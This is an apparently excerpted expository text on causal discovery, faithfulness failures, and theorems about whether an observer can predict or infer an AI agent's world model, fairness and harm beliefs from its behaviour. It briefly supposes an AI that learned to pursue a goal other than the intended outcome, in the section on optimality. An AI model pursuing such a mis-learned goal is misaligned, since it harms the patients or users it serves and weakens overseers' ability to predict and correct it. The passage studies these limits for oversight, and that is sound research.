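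Many of these violations come from weak effects rather than cancellation, and missing a tiny effect is a much less serious error than missing a large one. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with every effect kept above a minimum strength. This made violations much rarer in trees, where only one path joins any two variables and nothing can cancel, but made hardly any difference in graphs with many alternative paths. The results also depend on the uniform distribution of effects, which real systems need not follow.

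Their analysis applies to methods that test for zero correlations. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, found similar problems with methods that fit neural networks to each candidate graph and compare the scores. They generated data from random five-variable models and scored every possible graph. In 6 of 10 datasets, at least one graph outside the correct equivalence class scored at least as well as the best graph inside it. With more data, the average number of graphs that scored significantly better than the correct one fell from 45.5 with 800 samples to 1.3 with 8,000. But in a separate set of 90 datasets, the method recovered the correct class in 34 cases with 2,500 samples and 35 with 8,000.

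Robins and colleagues prove that no method removes the problem entirely. In their example, an unobserved variable (Z) affects both smoking (X) and disease (Y). If smoking has an effect of 0.72 on disease, and Z has effects of 0.9 on smoking and −0.8 on disease, then smoking and disease are uncorrelated, because 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. Anyone who assumes faithfulness will conclude that smoking has no effect on disease.

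A test is pointwise consistent if its probability of error goes to zero as data accumulate, whatever the true model is. It is uniformly consistent if some sample size, chosen in advance, keeps that probability low for all possible models. Under faithfulness, pointwise consistent tests exist for some causal effects, but uniformly consistent tests do not if there may be hidden common causes or if the time order is unknown. For any sample size, there is a faithful model with a large effect that is so close to being cancelled out that it could not be detected in a sample of that size.

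This result concerns the worst case. Robins and colleagues note that a Bayesian can still converge on the truth with a fixed, smooth prior that gives some probability to every graph, because the troublesome models make up a shrinking share of the prior as the sample grows. In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, Spirtes and Zhang (2014) restore uniform consistency with a different assumption, which concerns only triangles of connected variables like the one in model A. According to Uhler and colleagues, this assumption is less restrictive than strong faithfulness, but the procedure sometimes returns "undecidable".

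### Systems that cancel effects by design

The measure-zero argument also depends on nothing coordinating the effects. An engineer who installs a weather-sensitive boiler coordinates them by choosing its response to the cold so that c + ab is as close to zero as possible. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellation is very likely in engineered and evolved systems. In their example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, which keeps C's activity stable when A is suppressed.

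Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues this using feedback controllers such as thermostats. Unlike the boiler in model A, a thermostat senses the room temperature. Kennaway simulated a controller that changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between a measured variable and its target, while a varying disturbance, like the weather, pushes the variable away from the target. The output and the disturbance both directly affect the variable, but their correlations with it were 0.002 and 0.043, both indistinguishable from zero in this simulation. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999 with each other, although neither directly affects the other.

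This pattern holds across a wide range of parameter settings, without fine-tuning. The controller's output changes at a rate proportional to the error in the controlled value. In the long run, a quantity that varies smoothly within limits has zero correlation with its own rate of change, so the output is uncorrelated with the error, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

Kennaway's systems contain feedback loops, which the causal graphs considered here exclude, and variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. In the simulation, the output and the disturbance add up exactly to the controlled value, so anyone who measured both perfectly would notice the connection. But when a tenth of the disturbance's variance came from unmeasured sources, the correlation between the controlled value and the sum of the output and the measured part of the disturbance was only 0.13.

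### What experiments can and cannot settle

With experiments, a weaker assumption than faithfulness is enough. Mazaheri and colleagues assume only that forcing a variable changes any effect it reaches by a single path, since there is no second path to cancel the first. In model A, forcing X must change M, and forcing M must change Y, but forcing X need not change Y. An experimenter can find the direct arrow from X to Y by holding M fixed at m while setting X to x. The expected indoor temperature is then m − x, which depends on x. If there are no hidden common causes and the experimenter can force enough variables at once, experiments of this kind identify the whole graph.

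Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, shows that hidden common causes can make causal structures impossible to distinguish even by experiment. His models have three observed yes-or-no variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones, u and v. In every model, x affects y and y affects z, while u affects both x and z, and v affects both y and z. The question is whether x also affects z directly.

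Two models, one with this direct arrow and one without it, give identical probabilities for passive data and for every experiment that forces a single variable. They differ only when an experiment forces x and y together. When x is forced to 0 and y to 1, the probability that z is 1 is 77.75% in the model with the arrow and 80% in the model without it. Assuming faithfulness doesn't rule out either model, because both satisfy it in the passive data and in the experiments.

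Another model with the arrow agrees with the arrowless one even when x and y are both forced, and so on every possible experiment on the three observed variables. The direct effect appears only when y is 1, and its direction depends on the hidden variables:

| u | v | P(z=1) if x=0, y=1 | P(z=1) if x=1, y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 77.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 90% |

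For either value of u, the two changes produced by v are equal and opposite. Since v is a fair coin that has no influence on y when x is 1, these changes average to zero in the passive data and in every experiment on x, y and z. The experimenter can detect the arrow by also controlling v. With v and y both held at 1, changing x from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that z is 1 from 80% to 76.25%. Faithfulness fails here even though no paths cancel, because only one path leads from x to z once x and y are both forced.

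Eberhardt does not know how common such models are and allows that they may be rare. They also depend on effects that combine in complicated ways. If all the effects are linear, experiments on one variable at a time are enough to identify the graph, even with hidden common causes and without faithfulness. In model A, this method finds the direct effect of the cold by subtraction. Forcing X up by 1 raises M by 1 and leaves Y unchanged, and forcing M up by 1 raises Y by 1. The path through the boiler therefore contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to a total effect of 0, so the direct effect must be 0 − 1 = −1.

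## A medical AI whose training behaviour fits two opposite decisions

A hidden common cause can also prevent us from predicting what a system will do next, even if the system has learned the effects of all its own actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with an imaginary AI that chooses between two treatments, d = 0 and d = 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and the AI tries to maximise the average of Y. Blood pressure, Z, has two levels, 0 and 1. An unobserved variable, U, stands for everything else that matters about the patient, such as fitness and attitudes to health, and influences both blood pressure and the outcome. U has five equally likely values, 1 to 5, each representing a type of patient.

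Suppose patients also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 whatever their blood pressure would otherwise have been. This is the intervention do(Z=1), and the AI has no experience of it. The table shows what happens to each type of patient under two causal models the AI might have learned, M₁ and M₂. Each pair of numbers gives Y under M₁, then Y under M₂.

| U | Z in training | Training, d=0 | Training, d=1 | do(Z=1), d=0 | do(Z=1), d=1 |
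|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

In training, the two models make the same predictions for every type of patient under both treatments. An AI with either model would prefer d=1, since 60% of patients do well with it and 40% do well with d=0. After the second drug, an AI with M₁ predicts that 80% of patients will do well with d=1 and 20% with d=0, so it stays with d=1. An AI with M₂ predicts 40% with d=1 and 80% with d=0, so it switches to d=0. If M₁ is true and the AI has learned M₂, 20% of patients do well after the switch, when 80% would have done well with d=1.

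The disagreement comes entirely from types 2, 3 and 5, who never have Z=1 in training. The patients who do have it are all of type 1 or type 4, and all of them do well with d=1, while only half do with d=0. These rates need not hold for patients on the second drug, because it gives Z=1 to everybody, including types 2, 3 and 5.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for all the observed variables after each decision it could make there. This AI is grounded in its training environment, so it already predicts the effects of its own decisions correctly. The two models predict different effects for an intervention on blood pressure, which is not one of the AI's possible decisions. More training of the same kind would not distinguish the models, but a trial of both treatments on patients who take the second drug would. Richens and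 Everitt's theorem about agents that perform well across a large range of changes does not apply, because this AI has been shown to perform well in only one environment.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The general result behind the example is the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. It sorts questions about a causal model into three layers: what we would observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened to the same individuals if something had been different (counterfactual questions).

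The layers can support different decisions. In an invented population whose members choose between a human physician and an AI physician, 90% of those who choose the AI survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the human. But about 89% would survive if everyone were assigned to the AI, and about 94% if everyone were assigned to the human. The counterfactual answers support a third policy, which is the best one, of giving all patients the physician they would not have chosen. Patients who would choose the AI do better with the human (98% survive instead of 90%), and patients who would choose the human do better with the AI (85% instead of 80%).

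For a given causal model, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches it on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The theorem states that the causal models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero, as do models whose effects exactly cancel.

"Almost always" means that for almost every causal model, the lower layer leaves at least one question in the higher layer open, though it may well settle others. The "almost" is unnecessary for the step from passive data to interventions, because for every model, some other model produces the same passive data but different effects under intervention. The exceptions arise only between experiments and counterfactuals. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always copies X, experiments on the two variables settle every counterfactual question about them.

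Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that does not rely on measure. They show that the exceptional models form a "meager" set, which is small in a topological sense. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models whose variables are coarse summaries of more detailed ones, such as blood pressure recorded only as high or low.

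The theorem compares the true model with every acyclic causal model of the same observed variables. A researcher who knows the causal graph or assumes faithfulness can rule out many of the alternatives. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their result does not make causal inference impossible.

The medical AI's data cover the effects of both treatments, so they are not purely passive. But among patients on any one treatment, the AI has only observed blood pressure, so it would still have to use passive data to predict the effect of forcing blood pressure to a given value. The theorem guarantees that some question about such an intervention stays open, but not that the answer affects which treatment is best. Bellot and colleagues needed a separate analysis to find out when it does.

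### What behaviour can rule out

An observer can still draw some conclusions from the training record. In the example, types 1 and 4 have Z=1 anyway, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Both do well with d=1, so at least 40% of all patients must do well with d=1 after the drug. If the other three types also do well, the figure is 100%. With d=0, only type 4 is certain to do well and only type 1 is certain not to, so the figure lies between 20% and 80%.

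The preference gap is the expected outcome of one decision minus that of another, according to the AI's model. For d=1 over d=0, it can be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is its value in M₂. For d=0 over d=1, it can be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Without any data, both minimums would be −1. The record therefore narrows the range of possible gaps, but the AI could still prefer either treatment. The observer can calculate these bounds without knowing anyone's type, since they depend only on how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment.

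Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable under new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best one in any model that fits the record. The AI is strongly predictable if the same decision is best in all those models. The two notions coincide when there are two treatments, but with ten, an observer might exclude one dangerous treatment without knowing which of the other nine the AI will choose, and that could be enough for safety.

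Suppose that Y is either 0 or 1 and that the AI has no information about individual patients when it chooses. The record then rules out decision d* under do(Z=z) if and only if there is an alternative d for which

P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P_d*(Z=z, Y=0) > 1

Here P_d is the probability in training after decision d. The first term is the probability that a patient already had the new value of Z and did well with d, and the second is the probability that a patient had that value and did badly with d*. If the treatment does not affect Z, the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the patients had that value in training. In the example only 40% did, so no pattern of outcomes could have ruled out either treatment.

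The AI's decision would be predictable if 80% of patients had Z=1 in training, and 90% of those patients did well with d=1 but only 30% with d=0. After the second drug, at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all patients would do well with d=1, compared with at most 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 44% with d=0. An AI that maximises the average outcome would therefore choose d=1, whatever its model predicts for the 20% of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes.

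The condition is harder to meet if the AI first sees something about each patient, such as a test result. The second drug might alter the test result, so patients with a given result may differ from those who had it before. If the treatment affects neither the result nor Z, the record can rule out a decision for patients with that result only if the result and Z=1 occurred together in training more often than Z=0 did. If 80% of patients have Z=1, a result that only 10% of patients have is too rare, because at most 10% can have both the result and Z=1, while 20% have Z=0. For a characteristic such as age, the observer could add the assumption that no drug changes it and obtain narrower bounds.

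An AI is easier to predict when it has experienced more environments. For example, if the new conditions fix both blood pressure and heart rate, a record of patients with only their heart rate fixed gives bounds at least as narrow as those from a record of ordinary patients. But if the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure will change, and not how, we can infer nothing about its next choice from its past behaviour, and the gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

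Bellot and colleagues also consider a case between these extremes. The AI moves to a population of older patients, and it has information that 90% of them have Z=1 but not about why. For patients with Z=1, their formula guarantees only that the gap in favour of d=1 is no lower than about −0.56, and it gives no guarantee about the gap in favour of d=0. The formula does not always give the tightest possible bound, so the AI might be more predictable than this suggests.

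### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues use "belief" to mean any probability that the AI's causal model implies. With this definition, they ask whether someone watching the AI could tell that it expects its decisions to be unfair or harmful.

They define fairness counterfactually. A decision is fair to people in one group if their expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another. Let Z now stand for group membership instead of blood pressure. For members of group 0 who receive a given treatment, the fairness gap is their expected outcome had they belonged to group 1, minus their actual expected outcome. The record determines their actual expected outcome but places no limit on the counterfactual one, because nobody in group 0 was ever in group 1.

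In the example, group 0 consists of types 2, 3 and 5, and a third of them do well with d=1. Had they belonged to group 1, two thirds would have done well according to M₁ and none according to M₂. The gap is therefore +1/3 in M₁ and −1/3 in M₂. Bellot and colleagues prove that the possible values of this gap always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that an AI expects its decision to be unfair, or that it expects the decision to be even approximately fair.

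They also examine direct discrimination, which is the difference between the average outcome if everyone were assigned to one group and the average if everyone were assigned to the other, with all the AI's other inputs unchanged. The AI's behaviour constrains this difference but can't rule out zero here either, because ruling it out would require two separate shares of the population to add up to more than 100%.

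Harm is easier to constrain. A decision harms a patient if the patient would have done better under some baseline decision, so the expected harm is the probability of doing well under the baseline and badly under the decision. If a share p of patients do well under the decision and a share p₀ under the baseline, the expected harm lies between

max(0, p₀ − p) and min(p₀, 1 − p)

(The paper's printed formula instead gives the limits for the share of patients who would do well under both.) For d=1 with d=0 as the baseline, the limits on harm are 0 and 0.4. The harm is 0.2 in both M₁ and M₂, since only type 3 patients would have done better with d=0.

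Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment for which both limits are possible. In a perfect randomised trial, half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. In one model that fits this result, the treatment affects nobody's survival. In another, it saves half the patients and kills the other half. The expected harm is 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, and no further trial of the treatment on the same population would distinguish them.

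The lower limit on expected harm is above zero only if the decision does worse on average than the baseline. An AI that maximises the average outcome would not choose such a decision, so we can never prove from its training record that it expects its preferred treatment to harm anyone. The upper limit is more useful, because if 95% of patients do well with a treatment, the AI can expect it to harm at most 5% of them.

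### Optimality and the world model

All these results assume that the AI maximises the expected outcome according to a single causal model. As in Richens and Everitt's definition, the model only has to describe the AI's choices. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may behave too inconsistently for any such model to describe.

The negative results hardly depend on this assumption, because if a perfectly consistent AI could choose either treatment after the second drug, so could one that makes mistakes. The positive results do depend on it. In the case where 80% of patients had Z=1, an AI that chose treatments out of habit, or by rules that no single causal model could reproduce, might still pick the treatment that the record rules out. To allow for imperfect optimisation, Bellot and colleagues require the preference gap to exceed a margin, the smallest difference that reliably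 affects the AI's choice. In the 80% case the gap is at least 0.72 − 0.44 = 0.28, so the prediction holds for any margin below 0.28.

Optimal behaviour also makes the record harder to collect, because the observer needs outcomes for both treatments and an AI that always gave patients the better one would produce none for d=0. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the AI tries every decision at least some of the time, for instance while it explores before settling on a policy.

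The AI's model may also be slightly wrong about the training environment. If its probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event), the exact minimum gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.6 and −0.9, because such an error can lower each relevant probability by as much as 0.1. Randomly sampling possible models gives estimates of −0.55 and −0.88.

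More seriously, the AI may have learned to pursue something other than Y. If we know nothing about how its real goal relates to Y, the record does not limit what its preferences could be. But suppose at least 90% of patients who do well by the intended measure also do well by the AI's own measure. Then the gaps cannot fall below −0.64 and −0.82.

Other assumptions make the AI easier to predict. If its model contains no hidden common cause of blood pressure and the outcome, then forcing Z to 1 leads to the same results as observing it at 1. The AI would expect everyone to do well with d=1 and half to do well with d=0, so it would choose d=1. This assumption rules out both M₁ and M₂, because U is such a cause in each. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also narrow under a weaker assumption, that hidden common causes stop mattering once some further measured variable is known.

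## Agents that cope with changed conditions: when performance fixes the causal model

The medical AI could have learned either of two causal models because it had performed well in only one environment. If it also chose the better treatment after the second drug, and after every other change of that kind, we could be much more certain which model it had learned. This idea underlies Richens and Everitt's theorem, which is the best argument that capable systems must agree about causes. The theorem applies regardless of how a system is designed or how it learned, because it uses only the system's decisions.

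### Which changes the agent must handle

The agent makes a single decision, sometimes after observing part of its environment, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score. A distribution shift changes the process that produces the data between training and use. The agent is told exactly what has changed and has to decide without retraining or practice. A doctor is in this position after moving to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. An agent that has to detect the change itself faces a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.

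The theorem concerns local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. If f is constant, this is do(X=x). Other choices of f add a fixed amount to every value or swap "yes" and "no". Richens and Everitt chose these interventions because they make sense under any causal graph. An intervention that made sleep depend on exercise, by contrast, would create a loop if sleep already affected exercise. The theorem also covers mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another the rest of the time.

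The agent's regret has to stay low under every one of these changes. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, fixing it at 0 and fixing it at 1. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million, not counting mixtures of them. The changes include some to hidden variables that the agent never observes. An agent with excellent average performance does not qualify if it does badly under a few of the changes.

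### How choices reveal the graph and the probabilities

An investigator who knows the variables and the scoring rule can work out the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. In the example of exercise and sleep, suppose the agent has to guess whether a person slept well without observing anything about the person. It scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The investigator wants to find p, the probability of good sleep when someone makes the person exercise.

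Asking for a guess under forced exercise shows only whether p, the probability that the person then sleeps well, is above or below 0.5. To find the size of p, the investigator asks for a guess when someone makes the person exercise with probability q, and otherwise a noisy night guarantees bad sleep. The guess "well" is then right with probability qp, and "badly" with probability 1 − qp. The best guess therefore changes from "badly" to "well" as q rises past 1/(2p).

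If exercise affects sleep, p is 0.8 and the agent switches at q = 0.625. If sleep affects exercise, p is 0.5 and "well" never becomes the better guess, even at q = 1. In the first case, repeating the procedure with forced rest, mixed with a guaranteed good night, gives a 0.2 probability of good sleep. This differs from the 0.8 under forced exercise, so exercise must affect sleep.

The general formula needs only two quantities. Let Δ be the expected advantage of one decision over another under the intervention of interest, and let Δ′ be its advantage under a reference intervention that favours the other decision. The switch then comes at

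q = 1 / (1 − Δ/Δ′)

In the example, "well" has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under forced exercise and −1 after a noisy night, so the switch occurs at 1/1.6 = 0.625. The investigator can calculate Δ′ from the scoring rule and then work out Δ from the observed switch point.

For larger graphs, the investigator starts with the variables that directly affect the score. To study one variable, the investigator forces all the others to fixed values, so that the studied variable depends only on its parents. If changing one of the forced values alters the studied variable's probabilities, the variable that was changed is a parent. The investigator then moves to variables further back, which affect the score through variables whose probabilities are already known. This recovers the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the score, including hidden ones.

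The agent's choices may reveal nothing about other variables. If sleep affects exercise and not the reverse, exercise has no bearing on the score, and two perfect guessers could disagree about how strongly sleep affects exercise. There are also rare exceptions among the variables that do matter, such as when one variable changes only the spread of a second and the best decision depends only on the second variable's average.

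When the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate. If the regret in the example can be as high as 0.08, the agent may switch anywhere between q = 0.575 and q = 0.675, and the investigator's estimate of p falls between 0.74 and 0.87. If the regret is at most 0.04, the estimate falls between 0.77 and 0.83. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the largest error in any probability grows in proportion to the regret. The reconstructed graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

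In a test on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, the procedure identified the causal structure correctly about 90% of the time, even when the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference in expected score between its two decisions. Random guessing would be right half the time.

### Where the causal information comes from

This result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under interventions are already evidence about interventions. Perfect accuracy on passive data does not satisfy the result's premise. The result also does not guarantee that any training method will produce a robust agent. If the training data fit several causal models that call for different decisions, no method can guarantee good decisions without further assumptions.

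In an invented example, half of all patients have a disease. A symptom appears in 80% of those with the disease and 20% of the others. A classifier trained on these records correctly estimates that a patient with the symptom has an 80% chance of having the disease. Then a vaccine prevents four in five cases. Since the disease causes the symptom, the symptom becomes rarer, and the chance of disease given the symptom falls to 31%. If the symptom caused the disease instead, it would remain as common as before, and the chance would fall to 16%. A doctor who treats patients with at least a 25% chance of disease would treat a patient with the symptom under the first causal model but not the second.

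Richens and Everitt describe this as a transfer problem that contains a hidden causal discovery problem. Records of symptoms after the vaccine could show which way the causation runs, even without diagnoses, because 26% of patients will have the symptom if the disease causes it, compared with 50% if the symptom causes the disease.

The theorem covers only decisions, such as diagnoses and forecasts, that do not change the parts of the environment that affect the score. Robots and most other agents do change their environment. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such agents, but their proofs do not show this.

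### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act repeatedly and change their environment. The rules of the environment stay the same, but the agent has to pursue many different goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the complete state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is the set of probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

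A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door 50 times, and each push opens it with probability P. Before the first push, an investigator has the robot commit to a red or blue button. If it presses red, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. As k increases, the better choice changes from blue to red near the median number of openings. If a robot that always makes the better choice switches at k = 25, P must be close to 0.5.

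For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

N pushes require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, because each push involves getting to the door and then observing a result. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 for five pushes (n = 11) and 0.07 for fifty (n = 101). Two agents that both meet the standard at n = 101 can therefore encode probabilities for this transition that differ by at most about 0.15.

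Greater depth can offset a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as an optimal agent would satisfy the same bound of 0.07 at n = 901. Rare transitions are less well constrained relative to their probability. If P is 0.01, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent's world model need not represent the transition as possible.

The choices of a purely myopic agent, which pursues only goals that the next state decides, reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever those effects are, so a record of perfect choices is compatible with any value of a transition probability from 0 to 1. The choices still show which action is at least as good as the others for each goal. The probabilities stay hidden because the investigator sees only choices, and an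 accurate predictor that reported its probabilities would not have this problem.

An agent can know the transitions perfectly without knowing the causal relations within a state. Suppose each state records the air pressure and the barometer reading for the same hour. The agent could know how its actions change the next hour's combination of pressure and reading without knowing whether pressure moves the mercury or the reverse. If none of the agent's actions forced the mercury down, the difference would matter only if someone else did. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to the environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

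The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents that had learned from 500 random steps gave estimates with an average error of about 0.16 at depth 50, compared with 0.03 for agents that had learned from 10,000 steps. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the procedure can work beyond the cases the proof covers. But the researchers had built each agent around an explicit world model, so the experiment tests how well the procedure extracts a model and provides no independent evidence that agents built without one acquire a world model.

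### Average performance and hidden states

Both theorems assume that the agent does well on every task in a large set, and the second also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces these conditions with low average regret over a specified family of tasks. Its results are selection theorems, which show what an agent must represent to perform well.

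The proofs reduce each task to a bet. Suppose one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. If the agent takes the worse option with probability w, it wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so it loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible result. A loss of 3% therefore means it makes the wrong bet 4% of the time. When the two options are nearly equal, wrong bets reduce the result only slightly, so low regret gives little information about which bets the agent makes.

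In a fully observed environment, low average regret on bets like those about the door again determines the transition probabilities approximately. These probabilities describe the effects of interventions only if choosing an action amounts to do(action), meaning that nothing hidden influences both the choice and the result. The bets don't determine causal relations within a state or the answers to counterfactual questions.

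Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it cannot observe the whole state. Nayebi shows that it must at least remember differences that change its best bets. For example, two corridors may look identical even though turning left leads to a charger 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. A robot whose memory does not distinguish them has to make the same bet in both, so its average regret is 37.5%. An agent with low regret on such bets therefore cannot have this kind of memory.

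Agents can still make the same simple bets when their predictions differ widely. One that expects to find the charger 70% of the time makes the same bet as one that expects 90%. Nayebi constructs two environments in which some probabilities differ but the best bet is the same on every possible test. Comparing each event with lotteries whose odds are known can reveal such differences, as the mixtures did in the exercise example. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

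Another result compares two agents. Suppose that both have vanishing regret on the same tests, that the tests expose every difference between histories that calls for opposite confident bets, and that neither agent's memory contains any further distinctions. Their memories must then divide histories into the same groups and can differ only in how they label those groups. The last condition is strong, because an agent can remember extra details without performing worse, so good performance alone does not make two memories match.

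### Models trained on logged actions

Many world models learn from a log of actions that a person or another machine chose. Let z be the current state, a the action and z′ the next state, and suppose the logged policy is always a = z. Consider two models:

- z′ = 0.5z + 0.3a
- z′ = 0.2z + 0.6a

Both models predict z′ = 0.8z for every entry in the log, so if z is 10, both predict a next state of 8. Under do(a=0), however, the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 2. A longer log would not distinguish the models, because the action would still equal the state in every entry. Including the action as an input does not help either, since both models already do.

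Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study a harder version of this problem, in which the model must infer the state from observations such as images. They analyse a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which turns each observation into a list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next observation. The true next state is z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where z is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are matrices. All the variables are Gaussian, the noise is independent of the state and the action, and each observation contains enough information to recover the state.

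Two quantities, which they call identification margins, determine whether the model can recover both the state and the effects of actions. The first concerns the representation of the state. Scale the state so that its variance is 1 in every direction, and let R be the covariance matrix of the part of the next state that the current state and action predict. The eigenvalues of R are the shares of variance that are predictable along the matrix's main directions. The representation margin is

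λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²

that is, the smallest share minus the square of the largest. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. The square appears because nonlinear features of the state, such as the square of a coordinate, can be predictable only up to that level. With a positive margin, every true direction is more predictable than any such feature, so the training objective favours the true directions. With a negative margin, a nonlinear feature could take the place of a true direction, although in the experiments the errors changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero.

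The second margin, ρ, is the variance that remains when the state is held fixed, measured in the direction where the actions vary least. It is zero in the log where a = z. If both margins are positive and training reaches its optimum, the model recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection of its coordinates, along with the average effect of every action in every state.

A positive margin can still be too small to be useful. Suppose the logged actions are a = z plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two models above then differ on the log by 0.3 times the noise, typically 0.03. Under do(a=0) they differ by 0.3z, typically 0.3 if z has a standard deviation of 1. The squared difference is 100 times larger under the intervention, so a model could fit the log almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what happens without the action.

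Zhang and colleagues prove that a predictor with an excess squared error of ε on the log can have an error of ε/ρ when actions vary freely, though a particular trained model may do better. If exploration noise of standard deviation σ is the only source of variation, this error is ε/σ². In simulations with four kinds of nonlinear observation, models trained without exploration noise predicted the logged actions accurately and other actions poorly. When a planner used the models to reach a goal, its error fell sharply as the variation in the logged actions increased.

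Varied actions are not enough if whoever chose them knew something missing from the log, such as the severity of the headache in the aspirin example. The assumption of independent noise rules out such cases.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent tests of world models for robots and similar agents. Many tests measured how realistic the predicted video looked, but few checked predictions of what would happen after alternative actions. Yu and colleagues also point out that planners tend to find the actions whose results a model overestimates, so a model with a low average error can still lead a planner to a bad choice.

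### Which assumptions current AI systems meet

The theorems could apply to large language models and to agents built on them, since a prompt can describe a changed environment or a new goal, as the theorems require the agent to know. But the experiments accompanying the theorems use small simulated environments, and whether a language model satisfies the other conditions is largely a matter of judgement.

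Low regret under every local intervention is the hardest condition to establish. No finite benchmark can cover all the mixtures of interventions, and few real tasks come with a complete list of variables, especially hidden ones. A model that gives good advice for many changes described to it probably encodes much of the relevant causal structure. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they do not show which part.

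In the theorem about goals, depth improves the bound on P because the goals repeat the same transition many times and depend on how often it succeeds. Agents that complete long software tasks seem closer to the theorem's conditions, but a task with a hundred different steps may test each transition only once. To finish it, an agent has to know which actions usually work, but not whether they work 90% or 99% of the time.

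Such agents also run their code, read the error messages and try again, so some of their success comes from information they gather during the task. The bets about the door prevent this by making the first action decisive. Real environments hide much of their state, change over time and contain irreversible steps, such as deleting a file that has no backup. Nayebi's results allow for hidden state, but not for every other departure from the assumptions.

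How a system acquired its data matters too. Written accounts of people's actions often have the same weakness as the aspirin records. An agent that learns by trial and error gets better evidence because random variation in its choices works like an experiment. But as training makes those choices more consistent, σ falls and the possible error about actions the agent no longer tries grows as 1/σ².

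Two agents that succeed at the same wide range of tasks are therefore likely to agree about the effects those tasks repeatedly depend on. They could more easily disagree about rare events, causes within a single state, and actions neither has tried. An investigator could look for these disagreements by describing the same mixtures to both agents and comparing the points where they switch. This requires no access to their internal activity, but both agents must be trying to get the best score.

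## A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

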